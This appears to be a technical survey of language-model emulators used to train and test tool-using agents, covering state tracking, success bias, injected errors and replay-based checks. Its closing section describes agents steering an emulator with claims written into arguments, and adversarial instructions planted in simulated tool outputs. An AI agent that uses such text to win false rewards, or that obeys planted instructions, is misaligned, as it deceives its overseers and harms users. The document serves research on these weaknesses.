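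Testing the state requires a service that researchers can run and inspect, which rules out the live web and many commercial systems. *Qwen-AgentWorld* introduced AgentWorldBench, a benchmark that needs only recorded responses. The developers ran five models as agents on nine established benchmarks and recorded what the real environments returned. For the text-based domains, they took the first and last response of each rollout and three from in between, then kept a random half of all the samples. The resulting 2,170 samples each include the real history up to that point.

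A language model, GPT-5.2, sees the predicted response next to the real one and rates the prediction from 1 to 5 on five dimensions:

- **Format:** does the response have the structure that the real tool uses?
- **Factuality:** are the stated facts correct?
- **Consistency:** does the response agree with itself and with earlier turns?
- **Realism:** does it behave like the real environment, with plausible values and the right style?
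- **Quality:** is it complete without being longer than necessary?

The final score is the average of the ratings, rescaled to a range of 0 to 100. A false room price would mainly lower the factuality rating, and a room count that contradicts the list of rooms would lower the consistency rating.

The judge's matching rules depend on the type of content. Deterministic content, such as the text of a file that the agent wrote earlier, must match exactly. Content that existed before the rollout and that the emulator has never seen, such as the version of an installed program, only has to be plausible and correctly formatted. Runtime values, such as timestamps and process numbers, have to be plausible, correctly formatted and within a valid range, so the judge does not penalise a model for a timestamp that is 34 seconds off. In the hotel example, the price would have to match if an earlier response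 had listed it, but any valid booking number would be accepted.

They can also be too lenient. The judge's instructions for tool calls allow "reasonable variance" in real-time numbers, such as counts. If a response shows one free hotel room instead of none, the count is off by only one, but the agent will try to book the room.

The Qwen Team chose the judge by testing how well three candidate models could tell real responses from simulated ones. GPT-5.2 did best on average. It was also stricter than Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but all three ranked the emulators in nearly the same order, with rank correlations between 0.92 and 0.99. The rankings are therefore more trustworthy than the absolute scores, and a score of 58 doesn't mean that 58 percent of the responses were correct.

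| Domain | Share of samples | GPT-5.4 | Best score of any model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls (Model Context Protocol) | 13.2% | 70.1 | 70.1 |
| Web search | 21.1% | 37.3 | 37.8 |
| Terminal | 16.3% | 53.7 | 59.2 |
| Software engineering | 21.8% | 66.3 | 68.5 |
| Android | 9.2% | 60.0 | 61.7 |
| Web browsing | 9.2% | 51.8 | 54.7 |
| Desktop | 9.2% | 68.6 | 70.2 |

The highest overall average was 58.7, from a model that the team had trained specifically to simulate environments. GPT-5.4 followed with 58.3.

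Of the five dimensions, all three judges rated factuality lowest and format and consistency highest. The team published detailed ratings for the smaller of its two dedicated simulators, whose factuality rose from 2.03 to 2.26 out of 5 during reinforcement learning, while its consistency rose from 2.81 to 3.10. Its format rating improved quickly and then levelled off, which would make sense if a model can learn the format of a response from examples but has to know or derive the content.

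Search scores are low for much the same reason. An emulator can sometimes work out a terminal's output from the commands so far, but nothing in the history determines what an unseen web page contains. The judge's rules for search also penalise any result that factually contradicts the real one.

AgentWorldBench rates only the visible response, so an emulator that confirms booking B1 but omits the log entry can get full marks. The next sample starts from a real history, so the omission has no later effect.

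High ratings from a judge can therefore coexist with frequent state errors. Tang and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter model simulate tools from EnvScaler, the same source that Liu and colleagues used. DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged 100 complete rollouts, rating the tool responses 4.82 out of 5 on average and their internal consistency 4.72. It had no real responses to compare them with, because the rollouts took place entirely inside the simulation. Much larger models, with the tool's code and full state in the prompt, predicted the new state exactly for at most 25 percent of state-changing calls to EnvScaler tools, even with reasoning switched on.

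## State lost across a sequence of calls

An emulator that handles single calls well can still fail over a longer interaction. A language model keeps no memory between calls, so an emulator that receives only the transcript has to work out the service's current state again at every turn. To answer the tenth call, it has to combine the starting description with the effects of the previous nine.

Silent changes, such as deleting report.txt or booking the last free room, are the hardest for the emulator to track. Older lines of the transcript still list the file or the room, so the emulator has to prioritize the change it inferred over text it could copy.

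Suppose a user asks an agent to book a hotel's last room for Friday for guest G1, then wants guest G2 to have it instead. The agent should cancel G1's booking before making G2's, but it tries to book the room for G2 first. The table compares the real hotel's responses to these calls with those of an emulator that loses track of G1's booking.

| Call | Real hotel | Rooms really left | Emulator |
|---|---|---|---|
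| 1. `search_rooms` | One room, 120 euros | 1 | One room, 120 euros |
| 2. `book_room` for G1 | Confirmed, B1 | 0 | Confirmed, B1 |
| 3. `search_rooms` | No rooms | 0 | One room, 120 euros |
| 4. `book_room` for G2 | Error, no room free | 0 | Confirmed, B2 |
| 5. `cancel_booking` for B1 | Cancelled | 1 | Cancelled |

At the third call, the emulator repeats the availability list from the first call, which is still the latest one in the transcript. The false confirmation that follows is hard to detect afterwards, because once the agent has cancelled B1, the emulated hotel has one room and one booking, for G2, as the user wanted. In the real hotel, the room is empty and G2 has no booking. If the emulated rollout earns a reward of 1, training teaches the agent to book before it cancels.

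### How quickly models lose track

*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) measured this kind of loss in dialogues of 100 turns. Each turn reports events, such as a delivery to a warehouse, and asks about the resulting stock, budget or schedule. A program computes the right answer. In one condition the model saw the full transcript, including its own earlier answers, and in the other it saw only the new turn and a correct summary of the current state.

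GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B each answered about 60 percent of the questions correctly in the first five turns. After turn 20, their accuracy was only 8 to 11 percent with the full transcript, but 65 to 71 percent with the summary. When Şenol sampled several replies to the same question from GPT-4o-mini, their wording became slightly more alike as accuracy fell. Agreement between the answers in those replies did fall, but slowly and long after most of the accuracy was lost. Sampling an emulator's response twice and comparing the results might therefore reveal a lost booking late or not at all.

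These figures probably overstate the problem for current emulators. The models tested are old, and Şenol left out a stronger one, Gemma 4 31B, because even the hardest questions were too easy for it. The summary was also much shorter than the transcript (a few hundred tokens versus tens of thousands by turn 100), so the experiment can't separate the difficulty of tracking state from that of reading a long prompt.

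Drift also occurs in emulators used for reinforcement learning. *Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models* (2026) applied deterministic state checks to emulated responses from training rollouts. Both emulators it compared drifted as turns accumulated, though the drift stayed bounded.

### Keeping the state outside the transcript

The obvious remedy is to store the state and give it to the emulator with every call, as Gecko's state estimator does. In the earlier notation, the emulator then predicts both the response and the next state:

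$$(\hat{o}_{t+1}, \hat{s}_{t+1}) \sim M_{\theta}(\,\cdot \mid a_t, \hat{s}_t, d)$$

At the third hotel call, the emulator would read a room count of zero without having to search the transcript. Its response could still be wrong, since Liu and colleagues found that models sometimes contradict a state in their own prompt. An error in the stored room count would also persist until something corrected it, whereas an emulator that works from the transcript may miss the booking at one turn and notice it at the next.

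Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward*, describe a compromise they built at PayPal for shopping and account tasks. One language model emulates the tools and another tracks the state. The tracker rereads the whole history after each step, because updating only the previous state might let errors accumulate. The emulator reads the tracked state before it answers the next call. A lookup leaves the state unchanged, and an action such as adding money to a balance changes it only if the tool's response indicates success.

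In 1.33 percent of cases, a judge model found information that neither the scenario nor the agent's request supported. This rate rose steadily as the researchers removed facts from the scenarios, but it doesn't directly measure lost state. The tracker can also be wrong. If the emulator wrongly confirms booking B2, the tracker records B2 as a real booking.

In their survey, Li and colleagues describe "hallucination drift", in which an emulator's responses diverge from any real environment as the agent reaches unfamiliar states. One remedy they list is to back each synthetic environment with an SQLite database. A database keeps stricter track of state because its software can compute each change.

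### Replaying the agent's actions

To find out whether lost state matters, researchers can replay an agent's actions in the real environment. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, introduced this test. The agent first attempts a set of tasks in the real environment and then attempts the same tasks in the emulator. Finally, a program takes the actions that the agent chose in the emulator and executes them in the real environment, in the same order and from the same starting point. The consistency ratio (CR) compares the two real success rates:

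$$\mathrm{CR} = \frac{\text{success rate of the replayed actions}}{\text{success rate of the agent in the real environment}}$$

The five hotel calls would count as a success in the emulator but a failure on replay. The test is strict in that the list of actions is fixed, so an agent that would have recovered after reading a real error message cannot do so.

Li and colleagues fine-tuned small models on 40,000 to 70,000 recorded rollouts for each of four multi-turn environments. These were ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks; SciWorld, a simulated science laboratory; TextWorld, which generates text adventures; and WebShop, a mock online shop. For single tool calls, they used 160,000 samples from StableToolBench. The table shows how often the models predicted the next response exactly and the consistency ratio averaged over seven agents.

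| Environment | Best prompted model, one step | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, one step | Consistency ratio, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 77.0% | 99.9% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld | 73.1% | 98.6% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld | 49.1% | 70.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop | 66.1% | 79.1% | 0.67 |
| StableToolBench | 0% | 48.9% | single calls only |

One-step accuracy predicts the ratio poorly. The fine-tuned model matched more responses exactly in WebShop than in TextWorld, but its rollouts transferred far better in TextWorld, where differently worded responses can describe the same state. In WebShop, the emulator must invent search results, and the agent then tries to buy products that the real shop may not list. Giving the emulator real search results at the start, which a response cache could supply, raised GPT-4o's ratio from 0.56 to nearly 1.

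In ALFWorld and SciWorld, where the ratios were high, Li and colleagues gave the emulator the full initial state, including the contents of closed cupboards, so it only had to track changes. Many service emulators lack this advantage. In TextWorld, the emulator had no such description, and the ratio still reached 0.92.

Results were less reliable for weaker agents. GPT-4o-mini's ratio was 0.70 in SciWorld and 0.16 in WebShop. Li and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which came from GPT-4o and so had few examples of some actions that weaker agents take. When they trained on rollouts from four agents instead, GPT-4o-mini's SciWorld ratio rose from 0.49 to 0.81, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 0.87 to 0.75. GPT-4o-mini completes only about 13 percent of the real tasks, so a few successes can change its ratio a lot. Still, the problem matters for reinforcement learning, where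 an agent makes many unusual mistakes early on.

The consistency ratio can also hide disagreements about individual tasks. In *Beyond State Consistency*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the agent Qwen3-8B on 200 WebShop tasks. It completed 29 in the real shop, and 24 of the action sequences from the emulator succeeded on replay, a ratio of 0.83. But their figures imply that only 10 of those 24 were on tasks the agent had also completed in the real shop. They therefore prefer a pairwise ratio, the share of real successes that also succeed on replay, which is 0.345 here. The ordinary ratio can also exceed 1 if the replayed actions succeed on more tasks than the agent's real attempts.

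### Trace2Env

Long and colleagues built Trace2Env for systems that survive only as recorded interactions, or traces. A second agent, also a language model, plays the environment and can look up information before it responds.

Before any rollout, a model turns the traces into a "worldbook". Its schemas define the possible actions and the state variables to track. It also keeps recorded actions with their original responses as evidence. The model infers rules, constraints and conventions from the traces and adds them to the worldbook, with references to the traces that support each one. A hotel worldbook might define a room count and include a rule that `book_room` lowers it by one if a room is free. The model looks for such rules by comparing successful calls with failed ones, and a review step searches for counterexamples.

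All rollouts share the same worldbook, but each has its own state and its own memory of earlier calls, so facts from one recording don't leak into another. A trace can show how the hotel formats a cancellation, but it can't establish that booking B7 exists today. Trace2Env therefore labels each retrieved item as supporting, uncertain or useful only for its format. If something isn't in the stored state, the emulator has to treat it as unknown, not absent.

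For each action, the model proposes a response and a list of state changes. A harness, the ordinary software around the model, applies the changes to a copy of the state. It checks that each variable exists, has the right type and is allowed to change, and that the result breaks no constraint. If the proposal passes, the harness saves the new state. In the hotel example, the second booking would lower the room count from zero to minus one, so the harness would reject it for breaking a constraint against negative counts.

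Rejecting proposals doesn't fully solve the problem. In the reported experiments, the harness discarded a rejected proposal's state changes but kept its response, so an agent could still read a confirmation for a booking missing from the state. A stricter setting records a failure instead. The harness also accepts changes that no rule covers if they fit the schema and violate no constraint.

Long and colleagues ran the replay test on 100 ALFWorld tasks and 40 SciWorld tasks. They built the worldbooks from 40 successful traces for ALFWorld and 30 for SciWorld.

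| Environment and emulator | Success in the real environment | Success in the emulator | Success on replay | Consistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, plain prompting | 93% | 97% | 3% | 0.03 |
| ALFWorld, Trace2Env | 93% | 88% | 85% | 0.91 |
| SciWorld, plain prompting | 85% | 92.5% | 45% | 0.53 |
| SciWorld, Trace2Env | 85% | 87.5% | 60% | 0.71 |

A developer who looked only at success inside the emulator would choose plain prompting in both environments. Success rates are higher with plain prompting because the emulator then accepts actions that the real environment would reject. The SciWorld result is less certain than the ALFWorld one because the difference on replay is only six tasks out of 40 and could be due to chance.

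In one ALFWorld task, the agent had to place two tissue boxes on a coffee table. It wrote `put tissuebox 2 on coffeetable 1`, but the game doesn't support that command and responds "Nothing happens." The prompted emulator instead confirmed the placement, so the agent fetched the other box, placed it the same way and appeared to complete the task. When its actions were replayed in the real game, the agent was still holding the first box, so every later step also failed. Trace2Env correctly returned "Nothing happens," and the agent then checked its inventory, asked for help, found the `move` command and completed the task.

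In this example, the prompted emulator accepted an invalid command and then stayed consistent with that mistake, so no state was lost. An agent that can place objects with `put` has no reason to discover `move`, so the same false success could ruin many rollouts. The replay test detects both lost state and false transitions but doesn't distinguish between them, so the drop from 97 to 3 percent can't be attributed to lost state alone.

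The ablations, which removed or added parts of the system, help show where the improvement comes from. They used AgentWorldBench's terminal samples, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the emulator and the usual 0 to 100 ratings.

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Plain prompting | 55.8 |
| Five similar recorded turns in the prompt | 58.4 |
| Worldbook in the prompt | 59.1 |
| Harness without a worldbook | 60.1 |
| Harness, state and schemas only | 62.1 |
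| The same with rules and notes | 60.7 |
| The same with recorded evidence | 64.2 |
| Full Trace2Env | 64.9 |
| Full system with fixed retrieval and one response call | 63.1 |
| Full system without state tracking | 63.9 |

Recorded evidence helped most. Rules and notes helped only when combined with evidence, and even then the gain of 0.7 points was within the margin of error. Removing state tracking lowered the score by about one point, with a standard error of 0.8. This effect is small for a system built around persistent state, but these samples test one response at a time and supply the complete real history. The replay test would better measure the value of stored state, but it compares plain prompting with the whole system. Şenol's experiment is therefore more direct evidence for storing the state, although it used older models.

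The terminal score also rose with more traces, from 64.9 with 20 to 66.4 with 36, the largest set available, and was still rising. The worldbook helped more on tasks that also appeared in the traces, where it added 17.9 points over the harness alone, compared with 3.7 on other tasks. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the emulator, the gain on other tasks was only 0.6 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

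Trace2Env is expensive for reinforcement learning. Each terminal response took five model calls and cost about 19 cents, compared with 4 cents for plain prompting. At that price, 64 attempts with ten terminal calls each would cost about $120 for one task in one round of training. The version with fixed retrieval keeps about 80 percent of the improvement at 29 percent of the cost. Long and colleagues did not train an agent in the emulator.

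### Training an emulator to preserve decisions

Huang and colleagues address the problem by changing the emulator's training objective. Ordinary fine-tuning rewards an emulator for matching the text of the real response, even though most of that text may not affect the agent. Their behaviour consistency training instead rewards it for responses that leave the agent as likely to take its next action as the real response would.

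They start from a recorded interaction with a real response $o$ and the action $a^*$ that the agent took next. A fixed language model, the reference agent, reads the history $h$ and computes the average log-probability per token of that action, $\bar{\ell}$, once with the real response and once with the emulated response $\hat{o}$. The reward is

$$R = -\left|\,\bar{\ell}(a^* \mid h, \hat{o}) - \bar{\ell}(a^* \mid h, o)\,\right|$$

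The reward $R$ reaches its maximum of zero when both responses make the recorded action equally likely. For GRPO training, the researchers convert it to $e^{R}$, which lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose the real hotel reports no free rooms on Friday and the recorded agent then searches for Saturday. If the emulator lists a free Friday room, a Saturday search becomes much less likely. If $\bar{\ell}$ fell from −0.5 to −2.5, the reward would be −2, or 0.14 after conversion. An empty list worded slightly differently would score close to 1. The absolute value also penalises responses that make the recorded action more likely than the real response does.

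To test the behaviour-based score, the researchers altered WebShop pages by removing either irrelevant products or the one product the agent needed. The page without the needed product got a higher word-overlap score than the other page (0.96 against 0.80) and a higher score from GPT-4o as a judge (0.82 against 0.47). Its behaviour-based score was correctly lower (0.10 against 0.76).

The table gives the pairwise ratio before and after the new training for an emulator based on Qwen2.5-7B.

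| Agent | WebShop | TextWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.345 → 0.483 | 0.678 → 0.730 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.455 → 0.485 | 0.500 → 0.536 |
| GPT-4o | 0.760 → 0.840 | 0.990 → 0.990 |
| GPT-5 | 0.730 → 0.740 | 1.000 → 1.000 |

Across 16 comparisons, including those with a second emulator based on Llama-3.1-8B, the ratio rose in 13 and stayed the same in three. Two of the ties were in TextWorld, where there was little or no room to improve. The WebShop gains are based on few tasks. For Qwen3-8B, the increase from 0.345 to 0.483 means four more preserved successes out of 29. The researchers also trained each version only once.

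Qwen3-8B was also the reference agent in these runs. When Llama-3.1-8B was the reference agent instead, Qwen3-8B's ratio reached only 0.379 and the other three agents gained almost nothing. The method scores one response at a time, after a real history, so it doesn't directly train an emulator to stay accurate after its own earlier mistakes.

The clearest benefit of behaviour consistency training was for very weak agents. The small model Qwen3-0.6B completed none of the 200 TextWorld tasks in the real game but succeeded on 85 in the original emulator. In the retrained emulator, that number fell to 19, while GPT-5, which completed all 200 in the real game, still succeeded on 199. A rising success rate in an emulator can therefore reflect missing obstacles as easily as a better agent. Replay can distinguish the two, but it requires a real environment that researchers can reset to the same starting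 state, and Long and colleagues designed Trace2Env for systems that don't offer one.

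## Missing errors and the bias towards success

Real services often refuse a call or fail to answer it. For *Agent-Reflex* (2026), Dong, Yang and colleagues ran agents on nine public benchmarks and logged every tool response. About 14 percent of the responses were errors (24,510 of 177,700).

Success bias is an emulator's tendency to report success where the real service would return an error or an empty result. When this happens often, the agent's job is easier than it would be with the real service. In the tissue-box example from ALFWorld, the emulator confirmed a command that the real game rejects. Emulators also reject calls that the real service would accept. In two audits that counted both mistakes, false rejections were more common.

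### How real services fail

| Failure | Hotel example | What determines it |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid argument | The agent writes "Friday" where the tool expects a date | The call and the schema |
| Permission denied | The account may search for rooms but not book them | The account's rights |
| Sold out | Another guest has taken the last room | The stored state |
| Empty result | No free room costs less than 150 euros | The stored state |
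| Partial result | The list stops after ten rooms, with no sign that there are more | The service's paging rules |
| Rate limit | The agent sends more searches per minute than the hotel allows | Recent calls and the limit |
| Timeout | The booking system does not answer | The servers and the network |

An emulator can recognise an invalid argument from the tool's schema, but the schema doesn't show whether a hotel is full or a permission is missing. Nothing in the call or the hotel's data would cause a timeout, so an emulator is unlikely to produce one unless the developer asks for it.

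Some failures are also harder for the agent to notice than others. *Bench2Robust* (2026), a benchmark of how agents recover from tool failures, includes six types of failure with an explicit signal (timeouts, rate limits, server errors, authentication errors, malformed responses and changes to the response format) and three silent ones (partial data, stale values and false facts). In the benchmark, a call that fails with an explicit signal never takes effect, so the agent can safely repeat it. In a real timeout, a hotel may have stored the booking before the connection broke. If the agent repeats the call and the hotel has a second free room, the guest may pay for two.

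*AgentRobustBench* (2026) lists another silent failure for future testing, in which a tool reports success but changes nothing. An emulator's false confirmation looks the same to the agent, but there is no real customer to discover later that, for example, a booking is missing.

Training environments that don't use a language model to emulate tools can also lack timeouts. In *HealthCraft* (2026), an emergency medicine environment whose tools respond deterministically, tool calls are never delayed, never time out and never stop partway. Its developers deliberately left out these failures because the environment cannot yet handle simultaneous events. They included some problems that produce no error message, such as search results that stop at ten entries and laboratory results that arrive two hours late.

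### What an agent learns if `book_room` never fails

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a hotel room for Friday, or for Saturday if Friday is full. The agent attempts the task four times, trying Friday first each time. Friday is full, so the hotel's real booking system returns an error in all four attempts. The agent then books Saturday in one attempt, but in the other three it overlooks the error and tells the user that Friday is confirmed. Only the Saturday booking earns a reward, so training makes the agent more likely to read the error and try the other date.

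In an emulator whose `book_room` always succeeds, all four attempts receive a confirmation for Friday. A judge that sees only the transcript cannot distinguish the attempt that would have recovered from an error from the three that would not, so it gives each a reward of 1. Because the rewards are equal, the agent learns nothing from the task.

Without the error, the agent also has no reason to check availability. An attempt that skips `search_rooms` gets the same reward as one that calls it, or a higher reward if the developer favors short attempts. The agent may already know from earlier training how to handle a full hotel, but training with this emulator does not reinforce that behavior.

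How much an agent would lose depends on how well it already handles errors. *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (2026) made tools fail at random 10, 20 or 40 percent of the time. At the highest failure rate, a Claude model still completed 40 to 45 percent of its tasks, while a Llama model fell from 20 to 8 percent. In *AgentCE-Bench* (2026), rejecting 10 percent of calls at random noticeably lowered scores at every difficulty level. Both experiments imitate outages, which an agent can often overcome by repeating the call. Repeating the call doesn't help when a room is sold out, so these results are weak evidence of whether an agent would try another date.

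### Why emulators leave errors out

The bias towards success sometimes comes from the developer's documented instructions, which explain it without a theory of how language models behave. Zhang and colleagues told Gecko to invent missing data and let most changes succeed, and they built a similar preference into their instructions for converting tools into its schema format. The converter designs the success response around the tool's purpose but adds only a standard error object. It gives both outcomes the HTTP status code 200, which normally signals success.

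An emulator that can read the agent's task may also invent data to suit it. *Simulate to Generalize* (Lee, Chowdhury et al., 2026) describes SimSAT, a system that Apple researchers built to generate training rollouts with an emulator. In a published example, the user wants to remove every item over $20 from a shopping cart. The emulator, which sees this request, invents a cart with five items, two of them over $20. A real cart might have contained none, and the agent would have had to report that there was nothing to remove. The researchers tell the emulator to mix relevant and irrelevant items, but this doesn't produce cases in which nothing is relevant. I infer from the example that seeing the task may make such cases rarer, but the experiment didn't measure this.

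Filtering is a third possible cause. Moonshot AI kept only successful rollouts when it fine-tuned Kimi K2, and Lee and colleagues did much the same. For one of their two datasets, they began with 10,509 tasks that a judge model had accepted as well-formed and solvable. The agent completed 8,020 of them, and 6,265 rollouts remained after the judge voted three times on whether each one solved its task.

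Such a filter removes failed attempts but can keep rollouts that contain failed calls, such as one in which the agent finds Friday full and books Saturday. But because the judge has already discarded unsolvable tasks, the agent gets little practice in telling a user that a request is impossible. Filtering can also affect a dedicated simulator directly. MirrorAPI, for example, was trained on data from which failed calls had been removed. The filtering is well documented, but its effect on how often an emulator returns errors is still conjecture.

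The closest evidence comes from robotics. *MiraBench* (2026) tests models that predict a video of what a robot will do. In one case, the instruction specified that the robot fails to lift a milk carton, but the predicted video showed it lifting the carton cleanly. *MiraBench* attributes this to training videos in which robots mostly succeed. A text emulator might acquire the same bias from filtered records, though a video model is a distant comparison.

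Another common explanation is that developers train general-purpose models to be helpful, so they tend to grant requests even when emulating a booking system. This is plausible but also conjecture. A direct test would compare how the same model emulates the same tools before and after its training as an assistant. The two audits below count against a strong version of the idea, since a model with a strong tendency to grant requests should not reject so many valid ones.

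The best-measured cause is poor documentation. A tool's schema describes the arguments and the normal response but often omits the conditions under which a call fails. An emulator then has to guess those conditions, and it can return a success where the real tool would fail, or an error where the real tool would succeed.

### Emulators that reject valid calls

In *MCP-Persona*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) used 50 recorded calls to Lark, a workplace collaboration platform, to measure what documentation leaves out. Half of the calls had succeeded and half had failed. The researchers reconstructed the state the account was in before each call, so that a simulator could not fail merely because a user or calendar was missing.

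Researchers compared a simulation based only on the documentation with one that also used recorded calls to the live server. To collect informative recordings, they altered valid calls to provoke errors, for example with wrong types, missing fields, out-of-range numbers or contradictory arguments. A language model then turned the recorded behaviour into Python code.

| | Documentation only | With recorded calls |
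|---|---|---|
| Valid calls accepted | 12 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
| Failing calls rejected | 17 of 25 | 24 of 25 |
| Correct outcome overall | 58% | 94% |

The documentation-only version accepted eight failing calls but rejected 13 valid ones. Wang and colleagues attribute the rejections to constraints that the model invented. Its error messages were also generic, whereas the real server has its own error codes and nested formats. The documentation-only version's responses scored 0.23 against the real ones on ROUGE, a measure of word overlap, compared with 0.74 for the version with recordings.

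The wording of an error message matters because the agent has to act on it. An agent that has only read "Booking failed: no rooms available" may not know what to do with a numeric code that means the same thing. Because the better version runs as generated code, the comparison is stronger evidence about missing documentation than about how a live emulator behaves.

*SynthTools* includes a much larger audit of live emulation. The researchers sent each generated tool eight to ten test calls, and a language model judged the responses. In a separate check on 698 responses with known or manually verified results, this judge was right 97 percent of the time. The test calls fell into three types:

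| Type of call | Correct responses |
|---|---|
| Malformed, such as a missing argument | 95.9% |
| Well-formed, but breaking a rule or contradicting stored data | 83.6% |
| Fully valid | 82.5% |

The paper gives two figures for overall accuracy, 94 percent and 86.2 percent. The first fits its count of errors per tool, in which 57 percent of the tools had no incorrect responses and another 32 percent had one. The second fits its breakdown by type of call. A smaller manual check of 200 responses also found 94 percent correct.

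Results were best for malformed calls because ordinary code does most of the checking. For valid calls, the researchers found that most errors came from underspecified schemas, where the emulator has to make up what happens in cases the schema doesn't define. The researchers therefore dropped tools with repeated errors from the final collection.

Only 10 percent of the incorrect responses reported success for a call that should have failed. Another 58.3 percent reported an error for a valid call, and 31.5 percent had the right status but the wrong content. If the 86.2 percent accuracy figure is right, about 8 percent of all responses contained an invented error and 1.4 percent missed a real one. The tool definitions may contribute to this pattern because they list possible errors explicitly. The definition of an option-pricing tool, for example, includes six error messages.

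The researchers consider this imbalance favourable because a false rejection triggers another attempt, while a false success would enter the dataset unnoticed. This reasoning holds for data generated in advance, but in reinforcement learning a false rejection can directly penalise a correct call, as it would under PhGPO's reward. The agent could then learn to avoid the right tool.

Emulators do much better when they can read the rule that makes a call fail. Liu and colleagues gave seven models the tool's code and the complete stored state. None changed the state on any of the 20 failed calls, and six reproduced the real error message exactly in 80 to 95 percent of cases. These figures are rough because they come from only 20 calls. The same models also returned errors for some valid calls, such as the wildlife observations. Success bias therefore seems to depend heavily on what information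 the emulator is given, and a model that accepts almost everything under Gecko's instructions might reject the right calls if it had the code.

### Emulators instructed to cause trouble

In 2023, ToolEmu took nearly the opposite approach to Gecko. Besides a standard emulator, it included an adversarial one instructed to look for situations in which the agent was likely to cause harm. These situations need not involve errors. For example, a payment to the wrong person is more dangerous if it goes through than if it fails. Human annotators judged that 68.8 percent of the agent failures ToolEmu identified would be valid in the real world. That is useful for safety testing, where a person can review the failures and discard the roughly one third that are unrealistic. A training run would compute rewards from the unrealistic cases without any such review.

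Later emulators have used more specific instructions. The prompt in *CRITICTOOL* (2025), a benchmark of how models respond to failed tool calls, mentions that calls may fail because of invalid arguments, authentication problems or server errors. Under certain conditions, the emulator picks an external error at random and words it to suit the tool. In *Implicit Intelligence* (2026), the developers write down the preconditions and return values of every action, and the emulator only has to apply them. In the hotel example, one precondition of `book_room` would be that at least one room is free.

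*Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (2026) does not let the emulator decide whether a call succeeded. It compares the call with the correct answer, and if the call is wrong, the emulator writes a short error message, which rules out a false success on those calls. But the emulator sees the correct answer and is told to help the agent understand its mistake, so its messages may be more helpful than real ones. Gecko's validator, by contrast, must not suggest correct values.

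### Training with injected errors

Adding random errors to training is not necessarily enough to improve an agent. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026), researchers made tools return a "not available" message at random during training. At error rates of up to 5 percent, the test results of a model with 3 billion parameters changed only slightly. At 10 percent, the model learned more slowly and its test performance dropped on every metric.

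One likely reason is that an outage can make an attempt fail even when every call was correct, and training then makes those calls less likely. The agent learns something useful from an injected error only if it can respond to the error and the reward reflects that response.

Dong and colleagues sorted the 24,510 logged errors into eight families and, during training, replaced tool responses with errors that fit the tool. They drew evenly from the families so that rare errors appeared often enough for the agent to learn from them. They kept a task with injected errors only if they could verify that recovery was possible. During reinforcement learning, most attempts in each group were normal and a few had injected errors. The underlying tools ran as code with a database, so false successes were not a problem to begin with. A model with 8 billion parameters outperformed the baselines on a benchmark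 of noisy interactions, but the researchers also fine-tuned it on examples of recovery, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the injected errors.

Injected errors also complicate the reward, because they may change the right answer. *Controllable and Verifiable Tool-Use Data Synthesis for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a program to compare the agent's output with the original call and answer when these are still correct. If the agent should now respond differently, a language model judges the response, using the original answer as a reference.

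*Qwen-AgentWorld* provides the most direct test of controlled emulation. The Qwen Team trained an agent on tools that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to software. The team's larger dedicated simulator wrote all the tool responses, either with or without control instructions. The team then tested the agent with real tools on two benchmarks, Tool Decathlon and MCPMark.

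| Training | Tool Decathlon | MCPMark |
|---|---|---|
| Before simulated training | 32.4 | 21.5 |
| Uncontrolled simulation | 31.5 | 24.6 |
| Controlled simulation | 36.1 | 33.8 |

Controlled simulation improved both scores, while uncontrolled simulation made little difference. MCPMark has 127 tasks, so the 9.2-point gap between the two kinds of training is about 12 tasks. If the runs were independent, that would be about 1.6 standard errors, which is suggestive but not conclusive. The benefit of control also varied by type of task. On database tasks, uncontrolled training raised the score from 28.6 to 42.9, and control added only 4.7 points more. On file tasks, only controlled training helped, raising the score from 16.7 to 30.0.

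The team's explanation of the poor uncontrolled result suggests that the extra information in the controlled prompts mattered more than the injected errors. The team blames that result on a lack of grounding and identifies a sufficiently detailed initial state as the bottleneck for this kind of training. The controlled prompts described the hidden state behind each task, such as database contents, permissions and available services, and specified the final state required for success. The control instructions also included intermittent API errors, incomplete results and batch operations that partly failed. The team argues that these errors expose weaknesses that real tools rarely reveal.

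The two explanations partly overlap. An emulator whose hidden state includes the fact that the hotel is full can return the correct error without an instruction to inject one. To separate the explanations, researchers could train one agent using an emulator with the hidden state but no injected errors, and another using an emulator with injected errors but no hidden state. They could also check which tasks improve. If the injected errors cause the gains, the agent should improve most on tasks in which the real tools return errors.

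## Agents that steer the emulator through what they write

An emulator reads the agent's arguments as language, so a claim or instruction in them can change its response. Suppose an agent calls `book_room` and writes "Reception has already approved this booking" in the `notes` field. A real booking system stores the note as a string and checks the room count as usual. The emulator's prompt contains the note alongside its instructions and the room count, and the emulator predicts a response that fits all of them. If the hotel is full, the note makes a false confirmation more likely.

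Software that runs text from a form as code has a similar flaw, but programmers can fix it by keeping code and data apart. A language model has no such separation, because it receives instructions, stored facts and the agent's text as one sequence of tokens.

Text returned by a simulated service can steer the agent in the same way. The security benchmark *ToolHazard* (2026) inserts adversarial instructions into text fields of simulated services and leaves the harmless text around them intact. An agent that later retrieves such a field through a normal tool call may follow the instruction and abandon its task.

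### What the agent can write

| What the agent writes | Hotel example | Real hotel | Possible emulated response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A claim or instruction in a free-text argument | A note that reception has approved the booking | Stores the note | Confirms a room that isn't free |
| A false claim about an earlier step | A message that the guest has just added 400 euros | Checks the balance, still 500 euros | Accepts a booking for 700 euros |
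| A call to a tool that doesn't exist | `add_room` | Returns an error | Reports that the hotel now has another room |
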